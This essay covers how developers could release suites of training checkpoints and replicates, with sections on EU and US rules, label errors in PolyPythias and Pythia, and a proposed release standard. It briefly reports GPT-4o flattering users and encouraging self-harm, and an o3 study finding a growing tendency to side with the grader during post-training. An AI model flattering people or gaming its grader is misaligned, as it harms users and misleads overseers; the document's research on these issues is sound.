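In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make people switch to it.

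A suite of ten runs with 154 checkpoints each contains 1,540 sets of weights, and a developer who later regrets publishing any of them cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. Future techniques could also elicit more capabilities from an old checkpoint than anyone can today.

Developers rarely need to publish a suite immediately, because they can save the checkpoints during training and decide later whether to release them. They can also release in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then more widely through an online service, and finally out as downloadable weights. Waiting also reduces the marginal risk of release, because newer public models gradually surpass those in the suite.

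### Small, large and frontier models

Releasing a 1B suite adds little marginal risk, because K2, gpt-oss-120b and many other far more capable open models are already available. Someone planning serious harm has no reason to prefer a 1B model, especially a partly trained one. The remaining risks concern the training text, and the developer can address them before training starts.

For a large open-weight model, most of the risk comes from releasing the final weights. Releasing replicates with about the same capability adds little risk, and so does releasing earlier checkpoints if the final model's safeguards are easy to remove. But the developer should withhold checkpoints saved before an effective safeguard was added, as well as checkpoints that may have memorized private text.

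A frontier run is different because the final weights are not public. A late checkpoint would carry nearly the same risk as the finished model, and anyone who obtained one from 90% of the way through training would need only a tenth of the compute to finish the run. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits and continuous monitoring, for any open model more capable than the best closed ones. Early checkpoints may be no more capable than existing open models, so a company could publish those at less risk, and they would help researchers study how abilities first appear. Structured access is better than publication for studying behaviour that develops in post-training.

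### The EU AI Act

The Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. The Commission changed its original threshold after noticing that the examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover. The table compares the 10^23 threshold with the compute used in several training runs, estimated from parameters times tokens where the developer gives no figure.

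| Run | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| One DataDecide 1B run | 7 × 10^20 | Less than a hundredth |
| One of the largest replicated Delphi runs | 10^22 | A tenth |
| Pythia-12B | 2 × 10^22 | A fifth |
| Delphi's 25B run | 10^23 | About equal |
| K2, 65B | 5.5 × 10^23 | More than five times |

All 75 of DataDecide's 1B runs together took only about 5 × 10^22 operations. The threshold is only a guide, but it probably leaves the existing small suites outside these obligations.

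For larger models, the guidelines treat all stages of a model's development as the same model. An intermediate checkpoint is therefore not a new model, but the rules still apply to it. A replicate has its own pretraining run, so it would presumably count as a separate model. Someone who trains a published checkpoint further can also become a provider if the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. Completing a large run from its halfway point could exceed that threshold.

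The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of the paperwork, including the technical documentation for authorities. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A cautious developer who limits a suite to research use would lose the exemption, although the Commission's guidelines allow proportionate restrictions for safety. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must assess and reduce risks throughout development, so a frontier company could not treat the release of an early checkpoint as outside the rules.

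The Act also excludes models developed only for scientific research, but this may not protect researchers who publish them. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that the exclusion covers using a model for research, but not necessarily uploading it to a public site. The Commission's guidelines, published a month later, list a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. A university could reply that the Act's definition of placing on the market also requires commercial activity. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

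### US export rules

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule did not apply to open weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if their training had exceeded 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. This exemption was in effect a marginal-risk test. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A new regulation that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally removed the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports, so no dedicated category would now cover intermediate checkpoints.

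The government has nevertheless restricted particular models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to the legal publication Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the government first restored Mythos 5 to about 100 organisations and then moved to lift the remaining controls.

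That order concerned finished models that customers used through Anthropic's service. It suggests that a company planning to publish checkpoints from a frontier run could face a similar order, while a 1B suite would be an unlikely target. Any broader rule requiring a license to publish weights could face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under US law, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

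## What a release standard would require and who could set it

A suite of small models is unlikely to help anyone do harm, but it can mislead researchers if the models are mislabeled. Outside researchers have found several such errors in the existing suites, some after other teams had published results that relied on the labels. A release standard should at least prevent such errors.

### Faults in existing suites

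The most serious known error concerns the three 160M models in PolyPythias that were supposed to vary only the initialization. The download page from van der Wal and colleagues and EleutherAI's model card both describe them this way, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* compared the weights and found that all three started from Pythia-160M's initial weights.

The comparison uses a property of random weights. If a and b are two independent sets of millions of random weights with the same overall size, they are almost perpendicular, so

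$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2-2\,a\cdot b \approx 2\lVert a\rVert^2$$

and the distance between them is about √2 times the size of either. At step 0, the three models were this far from Pythia-160M, as they should have been. The first training step has a learning rate of zero, so the weights at step 1 should have been the same as at step 0. Instead, the randomly initialized weights were now identical to Pythia-160M's. Something had overwritten the new weights with the old ones, and training continued from there.

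The three models are not clean reruns of Pythia-160M either. The optimizer keeps running averages of earlier gradients (the directions in which the weights should move), and these apparently still included a gradient from the discarded weights. The first real update had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with Pythia-160M's, whereas two runs that start alike and process the same text should score near 1. By the end of training, the models were about as far from Pythia-160M as models trained with a different data order.

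The mislabelling could have led to a wrong conclusion about safety. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on the teacher's outputs, even when they seem unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher that prefers dogs writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer dogs too. An early theory suggested that this requires a shared initialization. If so, a developer could prevent it by training the student from new random weights. Anyone who tested that method with the mislabelled models would have been comparing models with the same starting weights.

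The team therefore trained new models whose initializations did differ. When students had the same data order as the teacher but a new initialization, 16% came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did. That is several times the rate expected by chance, so a new initialization does not prevent transfer. The rate was 47% for students with the same initialization but a different data order, and 97% when teacher and student came from the same model.

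The three 160M models that vary only the data order do start from Pythia-160M's weights, but their data orders do not match those of the ordinary replicates with the same seed numbers, as their description had implied. The team worked this out from the rare tokens that each model had not yet encountered at early checkpoints. If U_A and U_B are the sets of such tokens for two models, their overlap is

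$$J = \frac{|U_A \cap U_B|}{|U_A \cup U_B|}$$

which is 1 if the sets are the same. A researcher who looked up one of these models in the text records for the ordinary seed of the same number would probably have studied the wrong text.

The download page listed more than 50,000 downloads for each of the six models, compared with 1,000 to 2,600 for each ordinary 160M replicate. Automated programs may account for much of the difference.

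In Pythia, the problem is instead that one model stored numbers in a different format during training. According to a copy of the suite's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, all the models trained in a 16-bit format called fp16 except the 1B model. That model had a loss spike in fp16 that the developers could not fix, so they used bf16, which covers a far wider range of numbers but stores each one less precisely. Comparing the 1B model with its neighbours therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of number format. Ecosyste.ms also lists the titles of users' questions, including one about which format another set of Pythia models used and one about missing end-of-document markers in a released copy of the training text.

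Even a complete list of settings may not be enough to reproduce a training run. *Tracing Subliminal Learning* retrained Pythia-160M from its original seed with two versions of the same training software. The older version reached the minimum learning rate around step 115,000 and stayed there, while the newer one kept lowering the rate until step 143,000, which made its total learning rate over the run about 6% higher. The model trained with the newer version was also much slower to develop subliminal learning. The paper found the difference only because some unused weights had shrunk more than expected.

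### What a release should contain

A standard should require separate seeds for initialization and data order. Suppose y_ij is a model's refusal rate when it trains with initialization i and data order j. Then

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

where μ is the average, a_i is the effect of the initialization, b_j is the effect of the data order, and c_ij is whatever depends on the particular combination. If one seed sets both, researchers cannot separate these terms. Training every combination of three initializations and three data orders takes nine runs. A developer who starts from one run and changes one thing at a time needs only five, but cannot then estimate c_ij. Even a developer who can afford just three runs should record the two seeds separately, because this costs nothing and lets others add the missing combinations later.

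Packing documents into sequences needs its own seed, since PolyPythias repacks them for every seed. Pythia's sequences have 2,049 tokens. If a 1,500-token document begins 1,000 tokens into a sequence, its last 451 tokens fall into the next one. With another seed, the same document might fit into a single sequence. For research on memorization, it would be better to pack the documents once and shuffle the finished sequences. The same documents would then be neighbours in every run, however, so a large suite might include one run with new packing.

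The release should also include an index of the documents in each batch and their positions, along with the packing program if the developer cannot legally redistribute the text.

Developers should publish the weights at both step 0 and step 1. Requiring only the step 0 weights would not have exposed the PolyPythias error, because those files did contain new random weights. The optimizer's state at the same steps would have shown the leftover gradient directly, whereas the team had to infer it from a set of weights whose gradient it could calculate by hand. Later in training, developers need to publish only a few optimizer states.

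Checkpoints should be more frequent early in training than they are in Pythia, which has none between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Attention in the 14M models changed most in that interval. In one of the subliminal learning experiments, 160M models also became able to pass on a preference between those steps, and became able to acquire one between steps 2,000 and 4,000. A better schedule would place each checkpoint 10% later than the last. The number needed between steps s_1 and s_2 is

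$$n = \frac{\ln(s_2/s_1)}{\ln 1.1}$$

which is about 31 between steps 512 and 10,000, where Pythia has ten. At step 10,000 the gap reaches 1,000 steps, and the developer can save every thousandth step from then on. Developers should store the earliest checkpoints in 32-bit precision. In fp16, a weight near 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.000015, and the first updates can be smaller than that.

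Every file should have a checksum, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the file does. Checksums let researchers confirm that they are studying the same weights, but they cannot show that a label is correct. The developer should run a few tests for that before release and publish the code. One would confirm that replicates start with different weights and that training continues from those weights. Another would compare the tokens used in training with the data index. The test that Kuditipudi and colleagues use to trace a model's origin could check whether a finished model trained on the stated text in the stated order, as it did when it exposed the apparent mix-up in Pythia's 2.8B model. Logs of the learning rate and the exact software version would have revealed the difference between the two Pythia-160M reruns.

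A suite should also include one same-seed rerun, since numerical differences alone can change the result. *Tracing Subliminal Learning* retrained Pythia-160M with the older software and the original initialization and data order, but on eight GPUs instead of 32. Preferences passed between the rerun and the original only about as strongly as between models with different data orders. Without a rerun, a researcher could attribute an effect to data order when any repetition of the training would produce it.

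For safety research, each replicate needs a post-trained version. The developer should post-train them all the same way, record the post-training seed separately, and publish the training examples and any answers the models generated during reinforcement learning. Without these versions, each team has to use its own method to teach the base models to refuse, which makes the teams' results hard to compare.

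The licence should allow researchers to modify the models and share the results, because safety experiments often involve retraining a model to behave badly. The files should remain available for a stated period, with a copy at a second institution. When someone finds an error, the developer should correct the label and date the correction but keep the faulty files, because earlier papers depend on them.

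### Developers and funders

Ai2 already meets much of this specification with Olmicro, the suite it released on November 30, 2026. Wiggers reports 1,707 intermediate checkpoints from three stages of training, mostly saved every 1,000 steps. The suite also includes the training data, code and evaluation results. Ai2 advertises the "full training state" on its *Olmicro* page, which should let researchers resume a run exactly where it stopped.

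However, Olmicro has only one model at each size. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine, so nine replicates would take about nine days on the same machine. The largest takes a week on 16 such machines, so replicating it would require more compute, but still a modest amount for an institute that trains 32B models.

Some developers already produce partial replicates for other reasons. To make OLMo 2 13B, Ai2 ran the second stage of training three times on 100 billion tokens with different seeds and once on 300 billion, then averaged the four sets of weights. It published all four models and their settings. The models share their first stage, so they are not full replicates, but this shows that a developer can sometimes release models from several seeds without training anything extra.

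A voluntary standard could spread by example, as Pythia's design did, but it would depend on a few organisations, which can change quickly. In March 2026, Ali Farhadi stepped down as Ai2's chief executive, and GeekWire reported that Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, would take over temporarily. GeekWire also reported that Microsoft then hired Farhadi, the researchers Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, and Ai2's former chief operating officer. Ai2 has continued to release open models since then, but the survival of a suite should not depend on one institute.

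Funders have more leverage because they can set conditions before training begins. So far they have supported this work piecemeal. Oskar van der Wal started PolyPythias as an intern at EleutherAI, and Stability AI donated the computing time. According to van der Wal and colleagues, some of the researchers also had grants from Dutch and European public funders for other projects. CoreWeave provided the compute for *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, and Coefficient Giving funded it. Part of that support went to replacing faulty models that a short test before release would have identified.

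A funder could make the specification a condition of grants for projects that already plan to train models. It could require each team to save checkpoints and record its seeds, and withhold the final payment until the files pass the tests. This would add little to the cost, but it would produce a mixed collection of models, each built for one study. Commissioning a shared suite would cost more but give many teams the same models to compare. A funder would probably have to commission replicates with matched safety training, because few projects would need the full set.

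### Public computing programs

The largest current public opportunity is Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), an American project that Ai2 leads. The National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and the chip company NVIDIA $77 million. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced in May that the project's computing cluster was coming online. The first results it listed included models for video and images and a new language model design, but no set of replicates.

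A multi-seed suite would fit the project's stated purpose. In the same announcement, an NSF official said the investment strengthens scientific rigour through replicability. Ai2 also estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of the effort of training a model, and argues that publishing this work saves other laboratories from repeating it. Publishing exploratory runs would not supply replicates, because these runs usually change the recipe. But the same argument supports training some replicates. Even at $5 per GPU-hour, two more runs of the largest Olmicro model would cost about $215,000, or 0.14% of the award.

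NSF may still be able to influence how Ai2 uses the money. By June 2026, NSF had formally committed $18.1 million of its $75 million, according to a copy of its *Research Infrastructure* award record. The award runs until July 2030 and is a cooperative agreement, which involves the agency more closely than an ordinary grant does. NSF could ask for a small replicated suite as one of the project's outputs without telling Ai2 how to train its main models.

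### Conferences and regulators

Conferences can act only after training is over, so they cannot recover checkpoints that nobody saved. But they can ask authors to state how many seeds they trained and to release the weights they still have. This would help in cases like the unreleased 7B models of Madaan and colleagues. A conference could let authors withhold weights if the paper gives a good reason.

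Peer review is a poor way to check the files themselves, because reviewers rarely have time to inspect thousands of checkpoints. Conferences such as ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that published PolyPythias, would do better to require the results of automated tests.

Regulators are badly placed to set a standard for small suites. The EU's main obligations apply only to models trained with far more compute, and a rule written for companies would burden universities that publish research models. Regulators could usefully require frontier companies to keep their checkpoints and training records so that investigators can study problems discovered later. This rule would not require companies to publish anything.

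### The case against a fixed standard

Training recipes go out of date quickly. The largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, while Olmicro's models can process up to 64,000. Pythia uses attention in every layer, but 80% of the layers in Olmicro's models use a running internal state instead. A rule written around Pythia in 2023 might have required data on the attention heads in every layer, but most of Olmicro's layers have none. The rule's step counts would not have fitted Olmicro's three training stages either.

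Ai2 built Olmicro because language models had changed so much since Pythia. This is a good reason to leave architecture, data and model size out of the standard, but it does not weaken the case for recording seeds or testing labels, since both can be done with any recipe. Old suites also remain in use for a long time. The PolyPythias page listed 2.85 million downloads for Pythia-160M.

The stronger objection is that a mandate could lead to fewer releases. If the rules required three seeds, a developer who had planned to publish one well-documented run might publish only the final weights, or nothing. K2 would have failed such a rule, and researchers would have lost one of the few detailed records of a large training run. A requirement to publish the full training text could also exclude developers who have the right to train on a text but not to distribute it.

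A two-level standard would avoid most of this harm. Any developer could meet the first level at little cost, and funders would require the second only when they pay for a suite.

| Item | Any research release | Commissioned suite |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | One or more | At least three per recipe, plus one same-seed rerun |
| Seeds | Recorded separately | Varied separately in some runs |
| Starting weights | Steps 0 and 1 | Steps 0 and 1, with optimizer states |
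| Training text | Description and, where possible, an index | Full index for every run, with fixed packing |
| Checkpoints | Those the developer saved | Dense early schedule, then regular intervals |
| Verification | Checksums, software version and learning-rate log | The same, plus published tests of every label |
| Post-training | Optional | Identical for every replicate |
| Hosting | A stated period | A stated period, with a second host |

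The first level would work best as a label that developers can claim and others can check. Neither level should be a legal condition for releasing a model. If a run meets only some of the items, its developer should still publish the run and list the missing items.

### Structured access to frontier checkpoints

Frontier checkpoints need separate rules because a company that will not publish its final weights cannot meet a standard that requires public downloads. For these models, the standard would specify what the company must keep and what approved researchers may do with it.

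The most useful checkpoints would come from post-training, where the o3 study found a growing tendency to side with the grader. Researchers would also need permission to fine-tune these checkpoints, as Højmark and colleagues did. The company could keep control of the weights by running the researchers' code on its own computers.

Replicates matter at this level too, since the o3 study covered only one run. A company could repeat the reinforcement learning stage from the same base model with two new seeds and give researchers access to matching checkpoints from all three runs. If repeating this stage for its largest model would cost too much, it could use a smaller model from the same family.

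Researchers also need to know that they are testing the right files. A company could announce its checkpoint schedule before training and publish a checksum for each checkpoint when it is saved. The checksums would reveal nothing useful about the weights, but an auditor could use them and the schedule to detect whether the company had later substituted a file or left out an embarrassing checkpoint. The auditor would still have to trust that the files came from the run in question, unless the company also opened its training logs.

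The developer and the outside researchers should agree on the terms before the work starts. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, the closest existing arrangement, shows why, because Apollo reported that OpenAI limited its access. A written agreement could list the checkpoints and experiments it covers, set a period for security review and let researchers publish unfavourable results. It should also reserve some time for the open-ended investigation that METR's evaluator was unable to do.

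The funders of small suites have little influence over companies of this size. Governments have more, as regulators and customers, and could make such an agreement a condition of buying a company's models. Companies could adopt common terms themselves, so that none gives outsiders more access than its competitors do.
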